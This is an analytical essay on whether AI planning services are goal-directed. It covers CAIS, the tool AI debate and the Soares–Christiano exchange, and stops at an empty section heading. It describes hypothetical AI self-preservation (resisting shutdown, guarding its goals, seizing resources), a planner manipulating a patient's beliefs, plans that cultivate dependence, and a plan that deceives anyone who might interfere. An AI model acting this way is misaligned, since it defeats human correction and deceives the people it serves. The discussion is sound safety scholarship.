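# Whether AI planning services that output plans rather than actions are goal-directed

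## What a planning service is and why its status is disputed

An AI planning service is a system that takes a goal and a description of a situation and returns a plan for reaching the goal. A person or another system may then carry out the plan. Researchers who study the risks of very capable AI disagree about how to classify such a system. Some think that, however good its plans become, it is no more inclined to act on its own than a route finder. Others think that a system able to find good plans for hard goals already has most of what makes an autonomous agent dangerous.

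Suppose a hospital's head of infection control asks a planning service to cut the hospital's rate of bloodstream infections by a third within twelve months, for less than £400,000. She attaches two years of ward records, the staff rotas and a supplier's price list.

A hospital administrator asks a report-writing system for a plan to reduce catheter infections. After an hour, it returns twelve pages recommending a checklist for inserting catheters, a different skin disinfectant, two more cleaners on the night shift, and a review in month four. If intensive care has not improved by then, the system recommends giving all catheter work to one dedicated team. The administrator removes the cleaners from the plan because the budget for night staff is frozen, and sends the rest to the ward managers.

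A connected system has the same planning software, plus access to the hospital's email and purchasing accounts. Given the same request, it writes to the ward managers itself, orders the disinfectant, books the training sessions, and adjusts its next steps based on each week's infection counts. The two systems may perform identical computations until they have produced a plan.

### The terms

A plan is a description of steps, possibly with conditions like the month-four review, that should bring about a stated result if someone carries them out. Both hospital systems used plan search. They generated candidate plans, predicted what each would bring about, and kept those that scored best. Some candidates will be plans nobody wants, such as moving the frailest patients to a neighbouring hospital. This would lower the rate quickly and cheaply because their infections would appear in the other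 hospital's records, so a search that scores plans only on the recorded rate and the cost will rank it highly. But a planning service doesn't have to search. Software can also write a plan in one pass by imitating plans that people wrote for similar cases, and it may never compare predicted outcomes.

An agent is a system that chooses and takes actions in pursuit of goals, adjusting to what it observes. The connected system fits that description. However, Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, said in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that the word has no sharp definition. He was inclined to use it for any system that plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed toward goals. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The report-writing system is an oracle for questions of the form "how could we bring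 this about?"

A task goal comes with a request and lapses once the system has answered it, whereas a standing goal persists across requests and the system would act on it unasked. If the report-writing system has only the task goal, it has no goal concerning infections once it has produced the twelve pages. If it had a standing goal of low infection rates, it might slant next month's answer to a question about the laundry contract. The connected system could also have either kind of goal, so it might or might not stop for good at the end of the twelve months. Whether a system acts is therefore a separate question from whether it has goals of its own, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as one. For now, "goal-directedness" means steering towards an outcome, but the word has several narrower senses, and a planner can be goal-directed in one sense without being so in another.

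### Comprehensive AI Services

The dispute took its present form from a book-length report that Drexler (2019) published under the same title as his talk. Writers on AI risk had mostly imagined general intelligence arriving as a single artificial agent that could do anything and pursued some aim of its own. Drexler proposed that general capability could instead come from a growing stock of services, an arrangement he called Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Each service would perform some task in bounded time with bounded resources, and one of them would develop new services. CAIS includes agents, such as self-driving cars, alongside other products, such as translation systems, which take in text and put out text even if they have superhuman knowledge of chemistry and history. Drexler would not object to the connected hospital system as such, provided that its task had limits. For decisions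 with large consequences, he expected the people in charge to want a set of options with the trade-offs laid out, which is what a planning service supplies.

Specialisation is the part of this picture that has aged worst. More than four years later, a critic objected in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that the report had neglected foundation models, single large models that developers adapt to many uses, and so suggested a world in which developers would train a new model for each task. In his own retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler granted that technology based on language models had gone far from anything he anticipated, but thought the abstract model still fitted well. The change matters for planning services because the same underlying model can now write the hospital's report and send its emails, so the difference between a planner and an agent may be a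 setting rather than how they are built.

### Why agents cause alarm: instrumental subgoals

Whether a planner counts as an agent matters mainly because agents may be dangerous. The argument that they are dangerous rests on instrumental subgoals, which are useful for reaching many different goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately aims at, so intelligence alone will not make a machine's goals good. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

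If the connected system has a standing goal of minimising infections, the list follows without any malice in the design. The system can't reduce infections if someone switches it off, and infections will probably rise if someone edits its goal. A bigger budget and control over admissions would also help. The programmers' instructions don't need to mention avoiding shutdown, preserving the goal, or gaining money and control, because a good enough search finds these as steps towards reducing infections.

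The scope of the argument is disputed. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that even a narrow goal such as playing the best possible chess can call for an enormous subgoal, such as turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery. But Drexler also notes that Bostrom's reasoning assumes an agent whose final goals concern the future. A system whose goal is to translate one sentence gains nothing from seizing resources, and developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency will tend to remove such behaviour as wasteful. On this reading, the hospital's wording matters a good deal, because "by a third, within twelve months, under £400,000" limits the reduction, the time and the spending, while "as low as possible" sets no such limits.

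The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*. He asked which choices instrumental rationality would favour if an agent's desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards preserving one's present desires, as Bostrom conjectured, and towards choices that leave less to chance, but only partial support for the thesis as a whole. That weakens the claim that any agent will seek resources, but not the worry about a particular agent with a particular open-ended goal.

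### The tool AI debate, 2012 to 2014

The idea of an AI that plans but is not an agent is older than CAIS. Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed it in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, who supported the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A year later he made it one of his main objections to recommending the charity to donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, and he offered Google Maps as a counterexample. As he understood it, the software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

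Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool using two programs, each with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed body of data. The agent's program then executes that action, while the tool's program summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate effects, and the alternatives that also scored well. He argued that programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation. Since neither step of the tool's program is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, he saw no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive. He also distinguished his tool, which had no drives to contain, from the oracle of earlier discussions, which he understood as an agent with its own drives locked in a box.

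He also answered the objection that a planner must act to gather information. The tool treats its data as fixed, and if more data would help, it prints a recommendation to collect some.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that "show the user a plan" is an English phrase, not a design, and that the difficulties reappear when one tries to write the design down. He did not claim that a planner must turn into an agent. Karnofsky had sketched the program as a loop over all possible actions, but no real planner can check every action for hard problems. Even a route finder that uses faster approximate methods returns a path that depends on the search method as well as the scoring. A general planner would need an account of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to search a space too large to exhaust, and a way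 to explain the result. Yudkowsky observed that Karnofsky's sketch included no explanation of any of these.

Yudkowsky pressed hardest on the difficulty of explaining plans to users. The chess computer Deep Blue's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. Making the system prefer plans that the user will understand is the natural remedy, but it makes the user's state of mind part of what the system optimises. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, Viliam Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system predicts that the patient will end their own life if told that death is certain and near, so it tells them that. It then counts the case a success because the disease is gone, the solution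 cost nothing and the forecast of death was accurate.

The example is a fair objection only to a system that scores its answers by what happens after the user reads them. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the subject, drew the distinction in her notes for *Superintelligence 16*. A system can search for the words that would lead to the best result when said to the user, or for the plan that would have the best result if the user carried it out. In the second kind of search, a plan too unappealing for anyone to adopt still outranks a more persuasive plan with a worse outcome, so the search does not favor persuasive wording. Karnofsky's tool is of the second kind. The user may still fail to notice something perverse in the plan, as with the transferred patients, but the search did not select the plan for hiding it.

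In another reply, *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong described a subtler effect that occurs even in Karnofsky's version. He noted that almost any plan will go better if the planner oversees it, so a planner will rate highly those plans that bring the user back for more advice. At the hospital, a plan that includes "consult this system every week" beats the same plan without that line, since weekly corrections help. The plans therefore encourage continued use without anyone having to build that preference into the planner.

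Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts possible systems into oracles, genies that carry out one command at a time, sovereigns that act on an open-ended mandate, and tools. It considers a planning service, which would take a goal and return a plan, as a spreadsheet takes a column of figures and returns their sum. Bostrom thought oracles would be the easiest of these systems to confine, but he did not think the spreadsheet comparison would hold for a powerful search, for two reasons. First, the search might return a plan that meets the stated criterion in a way the user never intended, and following that plan would be as disastrous as if the machine had acted itself. Second, the search might become so sophisticated that the software has to plan where to look and how to use its computing power, and that plan could include acquiring more computers or preventing people from interrupting the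 search. He concluded that it might be better to build agents deliberately, with goals that people can inspect, than to let agency arise unplanned inside a search.

His argument about self-managing searches assumes that a powerful tool would be a search process, which Grace questioned. A system that describes the consequences of a plan its user already has selects its outputs for accuracy, not for their effect on the world, and may do so without searching through alternatives. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raised the opposite doubt in 2019, when he reviewed Drexler's report in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. People who think well constantly choose what to attend to, which book to read or whom to ask. Alexander wrote that AI systems had so far managed without doing this, but he wondered whether they could go on solving hard problems that way.

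Another objection is economic and doesn't depend on a theory of search. Grace pointed out that a tool requires a human at every step, and if humans are slow and scarce compared with machines, their employers will want to remove them from the process. Yudkowsky had earlier observed that most existing software acts without asking permission. A car, for example, changes its fuel mix without first suggesting it to the driver. The infection-control head who approves every report unread for six months may well then ask for the connected system.

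The two sides left three questions about the hospital's twelve-page plan unsettled. Does a system that ranks plans by their predicted outcomes have preferences about how the world turns out, or only a rule for sorting documents? Could the plan cause harm whether or not the system that wrote it is goal-directed? And if the hospital connects the planner to its email and purchasing accounts, so that each plan runs as soon as it is finished, has it built the agent that the planning service was supposed to replace?

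## Drexler's argument that planning can be a bounded service

Drexler wrote his 2019 report largely to challenge the habit of equating very capable AI with a very capable agent. The tasks he assigns to services are bounded in scope and duration, and planning is a hard case because it fits that description less easily than translating a sentence does. In sections 26 and 27, he argues that even a superintelligent system could safely design things for people, and that people with access to one would have little reason to let it make their decisions.

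Drexler's argument rests on four premises. The planning people need has bounded goals. A system can do that planning as a series of smaller jobs, none of which is to steer the world. Developers who push the system to be faster and cheaper will remove whatever the job doesn't need. And people who can get excellent options from a machine don't have to let it choose among them.

### A design service, step by step

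Drexler's worked example is engineering design, a concrete form of planning in which the designer has to produce something that does a stated job with limited materials, time and money. Bostrom had warned that an oracle could become dangerous if it could model the outside world, make plans and talk to people, whom it might recruit as unwitting tools. A useful design system needs all three abilities, because it has to discuss what the client wants, explore candidate designs, predict how each would perform and explain its proposals. Drexler accepts that such a system matches the classic template for emergent agent risk, but he denies that this makes it dangerous.

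Suppose the hospital wants a new catheter that bacteria colonise less easily. An engineer describes it to a conversational interface, perhaps with a sketch or a reference to an earlier product. The interface turns this into an informal description of a soft tube that resists bacteria, stays in place for ten days and that nurses can use without retraining. Another component turns that description into a technical specification, with diameters, flow rates, permitted materials and a maximum price. It can also translate the specification back into ordinary language, so the engineer can notice that the maximum price rules out the only suitable coating and change the price or the coating.

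The system's core loop proposes candidate designs, simulates each one and scores it against the specification and against general constraints nobody thought to write down, such as that the tube shouldn't poison the patient. When the loop finds something new, the system stores an abstracted version in a shared library for later searches. The design then leaves the system. People and other AI systems screen it and compare it with rival designs, and a manufacturer may produce those that pass. Reports from the wards inform the next round of design. Separate development systems build and upgrade the design software.

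The core loop is plan search, so Drexler's safety argument depends on what surrounds the search and what the search scores, not on avoiding search. He notes that human engineers already organise design work in the same general way. He expects real systems to divide the work more finely, since designing a computer chip has little in common with designing an aircraft frame or a drug synthesis. Finer division also helps engineers find which part has failed. He doesn't think a single general agent would be simpler, because it would have to do all the same jobs, only hidden from view.

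### No component with a goal for the world

The safety of the arrangement depends on Drexler's claim that none of the components has a task that includes optimising its own structure or "a utility function over states of the world". A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and a system that maximises one picks whatever action it expects to lead to the highest number. If the outcomes are states of the whole world, the system has an incentive to influence anything that affects the number, including whether it stays switched on and who controls the hospital's budget. Bostrom's instrumental subgoals follow from this incentive.

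The catheter system has no such component. The interface is judged on whether it captures what the engineer meant, and the specification writer on whether the numbers match the description. The search scores a simulated tube against a list of requirements, and getting a manufacturer to make the tube or the hospital to buy it wouldn't raise that score.

This is a claim about the job that developers gave each component, and it leaves open what a trained network has learned to compute while doing that job. It is also easier to accept for a catheter than for the infection plan. The simulator has to model only the tube and the tissue around it to score a catheter, but its score for a twelve-month plan for the wards depends on a forecast of what managers, cleaners and suppliers will do. Drexler treats design as representative of planning in general, and I think the example makes his case look a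 little stronger than it is.

A system of services can also have properties that no single service has. Drexler addresses this in section 6, where he argues that a system of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. Services can compete for a task, or one can propose an action while another criticizes it, and a client can use one to check the other. The client couldn't do that if the services formed a single agent with one ranking of outcomes. Drexler accepts that people could deliberately combine services into an agent, and he says that the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern".

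### Why he expects the limits to hold

The request sets the first limits on a planning service. A design task uses limited means to reach an end limited in space, time and value, and once the engineer has her catheter, the task is complete. In section 19, Drexler extends the point to the work of running the services. Consulting users, choosing and configuring a system, supplying its computing power, checking its quality and upgrading it are also jobs that people need finished soon and at reasonable cost.

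Drexler's argument does not clearly separate the task of writing a plan, which ends when the plan is delivered, from the goal that the plan serves. Either can be bounded without the other. A planning service can spend one hour and a fixed amount of computing power on a plan whose goal has no limits, and most of the critics' objections to Drexler concern this possibility.

In section 8, Drexler argues that optimising a system harder for a bounded task can make it less dangerous, though many people assume the opposite. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers because its designers gave up everything that doesn't make it fast. Similarly, a planner that spends computing power on schemes for the distant future will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, so developers will drop it. This competition between designs is supposed to keep the systems within limits. For the argument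 to hold, the objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and the scoring must penalise resource use and side effects that people care about.

The condition about side effects matters a great deal, because pressure for efficiency removes waste but not harmful shortcuts. The plan that cuts the hospital's infection rate by moving its frailest patients elsewhere takes no extra computing power to find and costs little to carry out. Only a scoring rule that penalizes the harm will reject it. Drexler proposes training models to predict human approval and disapproval, and using them to raise concerns the client has overlooked, include standard features by default, drop options with predictably bad side effects, and help question the client about what she wants.

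Drexler argues that the purpose of human oversight in design is to get people what they want, so a firm that cuts the client out of the process delivers a worse product. Arguments about AI safety often treat oversight instead as something that slows development, so a competitor can move faster by removing it.

In section 27 he extends this to decisions with large consequences. He expects people to give AI systems direct control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile guidance or high-frequency trading. Strategy is different because there is more time, more at stake and less agreement about what counts as success. A machine that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could scan a short list and choose by instinct. Human choice also doesn't rule out a quick response. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which has taken decades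 of planning and revision but provides for an immediate counterstrike. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, perhaps because they have lost the trust of more powerful people.

That last qualification matters more than he suggests. The argument holds for people at the top of a chain of command, who answer to nobody, but the head of infection control answers to a hospital board. If the board decides that she adds nothing to the machine's recommendations, her preference for keeping the decision will have little influence.

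### What Drexler concedes

Drexler grants that his architecture could work as intended and still do harm, because people may want things that are bad for them. He points to news that spreads whether or not it is true and to foods that stimulate appetite whether or not they are healthy. Competition for market share would push AI developers to give people what they want even when it harms them, and a malicious client could use the same services to do harm deliberately.

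Drexler also grants that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. In section 14.8 he warns that coupled services could develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour, and says that the conditions for avoiding this need further study. He asks designers to work out how to make systems stable, reliable and transparent, and researchers who think in terms of agents to explore how a system that has begun to act like one might behave. Elsewhere he writes that somebody will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it.

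Instrumental subgoals also return in a weaker form. People maintain useful services, protect them from tampering and give them more computers, so a population of services will tend to persist and gain resources even if none of them plans to. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and compares them to those of an ecosystem or an economy. He thinks it is a mistake to treat them as evidence of a will. But an economy can be very hard to stop even without a will, and the same could be true of a population of services.

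### The first objections

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo responded to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several conversations with him. Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do everything. His central objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

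Ngo doubted that planning divides up as neatly as the design diagram suggests. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Developers could let the modules learn their own roles, which usually works better than specifying them, but then nobody knows what each module is for. If such modules counted as services, Ngo wrote, so would each lobe of the human brain, and the whole system would still be unsafe in all the usual ways. This is a good reply to the claim that no component optimises for states of the world, since presumably no lobe of the brain does that either.

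Ngo also asked what would coordinate the services. A system able to combine them for arbitrary tasks would need a broad understanding of the world, and its training would probably have to reward it over very long periods so that it learned to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo guessed Drexler would reply that this overseer would itself consist of bounded services, and thought they mainly disagreed about how much performance would be lost by dividing the work. Unlike a planning service, the overseer Ngo describes carries out plans as well as writing them. His point is that people may end up wanting more than a planner that only hands over documents.

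Discussing section 27, Ngo imagined a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on another system's execution of it, so the company has no reason to employ her. Its owners merge the systems and give the result a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. That is a large concession, because the planners in the story may have worked as bounded services until the owners removed the person who read their plans.

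Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wrote a summary of the report that became the main place where people argued about it. He repeated Drexler's argument that a bounded service has no use for instrumental subgoals, except those that would help with the task before its time runs out. Shah thought this missed the case that worried people most, in which a trained system keeps learning or planning while it works, which is the normal case for a planning service.

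In the discussion that followed, Shah argued that training removes dangerous plans. He said a system gets good at something by practising, and its first clumsy attempt to escape its constraints wouldn't help with the task, so training would discourage it from trying again. Donald Hobson replied that an algorithm that can succeed only at what it has practised won't be very intelligent. People often realise that a good plan must exist, work it out and carry it out at the first attempt. Hobson's reply seems right to me for planners in particular, because people use them to work out untried courses of action.

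Drexler gave a partial answer to Shah by email. He thought people believed general agents would be more flexible or efficient than services only because they had overlooked the machinery inside such agents and mistaken them for simple. Shah wasn't persuaded. In vision and language, systems trained as a whole had beaten systems engineers had divided into parts, and he expected the same to happen to services given enough data and computing power. But he thought it reasonable to expect that the resulting systems would still specialise in bounded tasks and wouldn't search broadly for long-term plans.

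### The plan to cure cancer

In the same discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai raised the objection that bears most directly on planning services. He asked why being bounded should stop a strategic planning service from answering a request for a plan to cure cancer with one that involves human extinction and steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere. A person reading the plan could reject it, but Dai imagined a builder in a hurry who had removed the part that makes plans readable and tuned the planner to write plans for machines to execute.

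Shah conceded that he had misstated this in an earlier comment. He said the dangerous subgoals would still arise, but "one level up", as subgoals of the plan rather than the service that wrote it. He thought this made them easier to deal with, because users could ask for a pragmatic reading of their request and inspect the plan, though he admitted he couldn't really say why.

Dai then asked what would prevent someone from connecting a plan maker to a plan executor, and the executor to the internet. Shah answered that Drexler wouldn't call the result the kind of agent that Drexler was arguing against. That kind of agent is trained as a whole to pursue one long-term goal, whereas the connected pair carries out whatever request it receives, and people can install a check between the plan and its execution. Shah is right about the difference, but the check is optional, and Dai was asking about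 someone who leaves it out.

Peter McCluskey, who had also reviewed the report, first replied that Drexler wouldn't consider "cure cancer" a safe goal to give to software. Section 28 supports this. Drexler says there that he finds it difficult to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task. The work involves laboratories, clinics, funding bodies and regulators, and the law already requires human oversight of much of it. He concludes that if safe methods cost little, unsafe development is best seen as a problem of bad actors.

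After rereading section 27, McCluskey instead took Drexler to mean that senior decision makers would have a planning service powerful enough to produce plans with dangerously broad goals, and would restrict access to it. This works only if fairly responsible organisations develop such a service well before anyone else. McCluskey found that plausible but thought it one of the weakest parts of the analysis. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, he wrote that he found it hard to model clearly how a world of services would handle the cancer example.

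The bounds on a planning service give some protection against a planner with aims of its own, but much less against a bounded planner that receives an unbounded request. To guard against such requests, Drexler relies on people breaking large goals into smaller ones and on someone controlling who may use the service.

### Restatements for language models

In his 2023 retrospective, Drexler reassessed the report in light of large language models. He had written in section 8 that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but by 2023 the same model could attempt both. Training one model for everything had turned out to be economical, which weakens the premise about efficiency. Drexler's revised view was that general capabilities can support focused roles, with developers using further training and prompts to fit a general model to a particular job.

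Drexler found it somewhat reassuring that language models acquire broad knowledge of the world mostly from text, with little or no trial and error in an environment. This means a system can learn a great deal without pursuing a goal. He also thought that language models had already become usable models of human approval. Other parts of his update were less reassuring. Language models can play the part of an AI system with goals, or propose plans for world conquest, if the prompt leads them to. He wrote that general agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had reduced their value.

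Drexler restated the argument most fully in November 2025, in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. He traces the belief that intelligent systems have drives to people having known only biological intelligence. He argues that evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that fails to preserve itself leaves no descendants, so every mental ability in animals developed to serve survival. AI developers select parameters, designs and training methods by how well the resulting system does its tasks, and nothing in that process rewards an individual system for continuing to exist.

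Drexler revised the article in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In both versions he compares AI to domestic animals, which breeders selected for being useful and pleasing to people. He argues that such selection produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when given a task or role and doesn't otherwise set out to do anything. This is close to a planning service that has task goals but no standing goals.

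Drexler names an important exception, the mimicry channel. Language models learn from the writing of people who want to stay alive, gain power and pursue long-term aims, and can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them. He considers this less dangerous than a built-in drive because developers can alter learned patterns by changing the training or the context. He lists other ways a system could come to pursue goals, including reinforcement learning in an environment (training by trial, error and reward) and companies using AI to maximise profit. Some of these are ordinary commercial practice, so the absence of drives "by default" is weak evidence that a planner trained by a company on long tasks will lack them.

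In the article, Drexler presents the 2019 design pipeline as a general scheme for organising work. Some models draft alternative plans, others evaluate them and help people to choose, and others carry out particular tasks with limited authority and resources. Further systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler describes the drafts as "information artifacts, not commitments". In a note to the original version, he added that corrigibility, meaning a system's readiness to let people correct it, isn't a problem when the plans include ongoing revision. The month-four review in the hospital's plan is a small example, but it works only if whoever carries out the plan holds the review and acts on the findings.

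In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler argues that people who think capable AI must become dangerous are making a claim about every sufficiently capable system, so to refute them he only needs to show that some designs stay bounded and steerable. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has followed Drexler's work for more than a decade, explains in *How and why to read Drexler on AI* that Drexler is trying to show people what AI they could build, and is neither predicting how they will build it nor quite prescribing how they should.

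On that reading, the argument of section 26 holds up fairly well, since a planner made of components with narrow jobs could clearly be built. But Dai asked what somebody in a hurry would build from the same parts. In the comments on Cotton-Barratt's guide, someone who had joined the 2019 discussion complained that Drexler ignores such questions. Cotton-Barratt guessed that Drexler doesn't think he is the best person to answer them, and sometimes finds that they distract from his point.

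## What goal-directedness can mean for a planner

Drexler holds that no component of his design service has a goal about the world, and Ngo replies that no lobe of the human brain has one either. Both can be right, because people use "goal-directed" for at least four different properties. A planner can have some of these properties without the others, and testing for each one takes a different kind of evidence.

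### Four senses

In the structural sense, a system is goal-directed if it contains a model that predicts the results of actions, a test of whether a predicted result meets the goal, and a search that uses both to choose among candidates. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar definition of an optimizer, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Planning algorithms meet this definition, and STRIPS, an early planning program, has this structure by design. Producing a good result isn't enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does no searching, and the person who designed it did the optimizing.

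By this definition, the hospital's report-writing system is goal-directed as long as it uses plan search. If its developers replaced the search with a network that imitates old infection-control plans, the system might stop being goal-directed while still producing the same twelve pages. It might also remain goal-directed, since Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network can learn to run its own search during training.

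In the behavioural sense, a system is goal-directed if it keeps reorienting towards the same target despite obstacles. An observer can test this without looking inside the system, by changing the starting point or blocking the usual route and seeing whether it reaches the same result another way. The answer depends on which obstacles the observer tries. A chess program will pursue checkmate against almost any opponent, but it does nothing if someone takes the board away. The connected hospital system is fairly goal-directed in this sense because it adjusts its steps to each week's infection counts. The report-writing system stops after twelve pages, so it can show this property only when the administrator says the cleaners are unaffordable and asks for another plan.

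In the explanatory sense, a system is goal-directed if treating it as having goals predicts its behaviour well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which holds that a thing is an intentional system only relative to someone trying to explain and predict what it does. Observers with different purposes can therefore disagree about the same system without either being mistaken. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) gives the example of slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A developmental biologist will model it as pursuing a goal, while a cognitive scientist, who looks for memory and mental representations, probably won't.

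Some uses of goal talk are still better than others. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that it is worthwhile when it unifies behaviour that a mechanical description would leave scattered. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. Saying that a thermostat closes a switch when the room falls below 65 degrees, however, already describes everything it does. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies the point to AI safety, proposing that people stop debating whether a system "is" an agent and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given what they know.

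A system is goal-directed in the motivational sense if it has goals that it keeps across requests and would act on without being asked. Chai and Railton (2026) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that today's AI agents mostly get their goals from the people operating them and are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans, whereas humans and other animals also form and revise their end goals. Bostrom's instrumental subgoals matter most for systems that are goal-directed in this sense, because a goal that ends when the plan is delivered gives a system no lasting use for them.

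Competent behaviour does give some evidence about structure. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem about agents that take a goal as input and choose actions in a finite environment they can fully observe. Suppose such an agent handles goals made of up to n steps in sequence, and succeeds at least a fraction 1 − δ as often as the best possible agent. Then an outsider can work out from its choices alone what each action does to the world, by offering it either-or goals and noting which alternative it goes for. If an action leads to a given result with probability P, the outsider's estimate of P is off by at most

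√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent that achieves goals of up to 51 steps half as often as the best possible agent, and an action that works half the time, the recovered model's error is at most 0.14. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover such a model from an agent that is good only at goals it can reach with its next action. So a planner whose plans work across long and varied tasks almost certainly contains the predictive model that the structural definition requires. The theorem doesn't show that the planner also runs a search. It also doesn't show that the planner has a standing goal, because the agents it covers pursue whichever goal they receive.

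### Planning capacity without goals

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024) breaks agency into four parts that different systems can supply. Goals are what an agent tries to achieve, such as having a cup of tea. Situational awareness is the relevant knowledge, including where the kettle is. Planning capacity is the ability to identify an effective action, such as going downstairs and putting the kettle on. Implementation capacity is the ability to carry out that action, which a person does with hands and legs.

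People already divide these parts among themselves. Someone who describes a problem to a coach and then follows the advice borrows only planning capacity. A firm that hires management consultants often borrows situational awareness as well, because the consultants know the industry. In the hospital, the head of infection control sets the goal, much of the situational awareness comes from the ward records, and the ward managers carry out the plan. A source of planning capacity, in the post's terms, is essentially a planning service, and the post cites Drexler's work as a major inspiration.

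Its central claim is that a system can supply useful plans without having goals of its own in any meaningful sense. In support, it argues that people can set their goals aside when they plan. A householder, for example, can work out a good way to break into her own house without wanting to burgle it.

The post also raises the possibility that a planner could have ulterior motives, as clients fear a consultant might. Its developers could give it a hidden aim, or it might acquire one by accident if strong general-purpose planning is hard to build without something goal-directed inside. The post distinguishes this from bias. An adviser who never suggests breaking the law offers a limited range of plans, but that limit is unlikely to develop into a search for power.

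The burglary example doesn't fully support the claim. The householder plans a break-in without wanting one, but she does so because she wants better locks. The example shows that a planner needn't share the goal it plans for, but not that a planner can have no goals. In a later review of *Decomposing Agency*, one of its writers said that it raised many more questions than it answered, and that they were not much closer to good answers after another year.

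### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, debated whether planning can stay free of goals as tasks get longer. Soares noted that the AI systems of the time were poor at long projects and showed little sign of wanting anything. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact.

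Soares defined wanting by behaviour alone. If a system brings about some outcome from many starting points and past many obstacles, then it wants that outcome "in the behaviorist sense", whatever goes on inside it. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges and crawled to the pantry to load itself with apples, people would reasonably start talking about its goals. Long projects in a complicated world keep running into surprises, and a system that wandered off towards a new target at each surprise would never finish one. Any system that does finish them must therefore be good at returning to a target. (Soares also thinks full plans for such projects are too large to write down beforehand.)

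A system's target may differ from the one its developers trained for or the one the user asked for. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented birth control. Soares concluded that a system with the wrong target that is very good at removing obstacles would treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

Christiano answered that a system can be good at answering "which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X in the sense that matters for arguments about risk. The test is to ask the same system about Y. If it finds equally good actions for Y, it is skilled at working out what actions lead to, and is not attached to X. Language models already suggest ways round obstacles when a user describes them, so by Soares's definition they already want things. But a user can change what the model wants by changing the prompt, and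 the arguments for catastrophe rely on people being unable to do that. Christiano thought Soares's case was persuasive mostly because it switched between two meanings of "want".

He expected a future system that earns high reward across many contexts to be particularly likely to want reward, or something that went along with reward in training. He thought this tendency would grow with general competence and had little to do with task length.

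Soares's defenders made some good points in the discussion that followed. One argued that the definition of wanting shouldn't include people's inability to control what a system wants, because how controllable those wants will be is a separate question. When a commenter pointed out that people can think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out, another defender replied that this changed the subject, because Soares was discussing whether a system can do X without wanting anything at all, not whether it can do X without wanting some particular Y. Someone who thinks up such plans will usually have another reason for doing so, such as winning an argument about AI.

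In a planning service, though, that other reason may just be to complete the request, which is a task goal. So the disagreement is about whether training for long, hard tasks gives a planner only task goals or standing goals as well. Neither Soares's definition nor Christiano's objection to it can settle that.

### The redirection test

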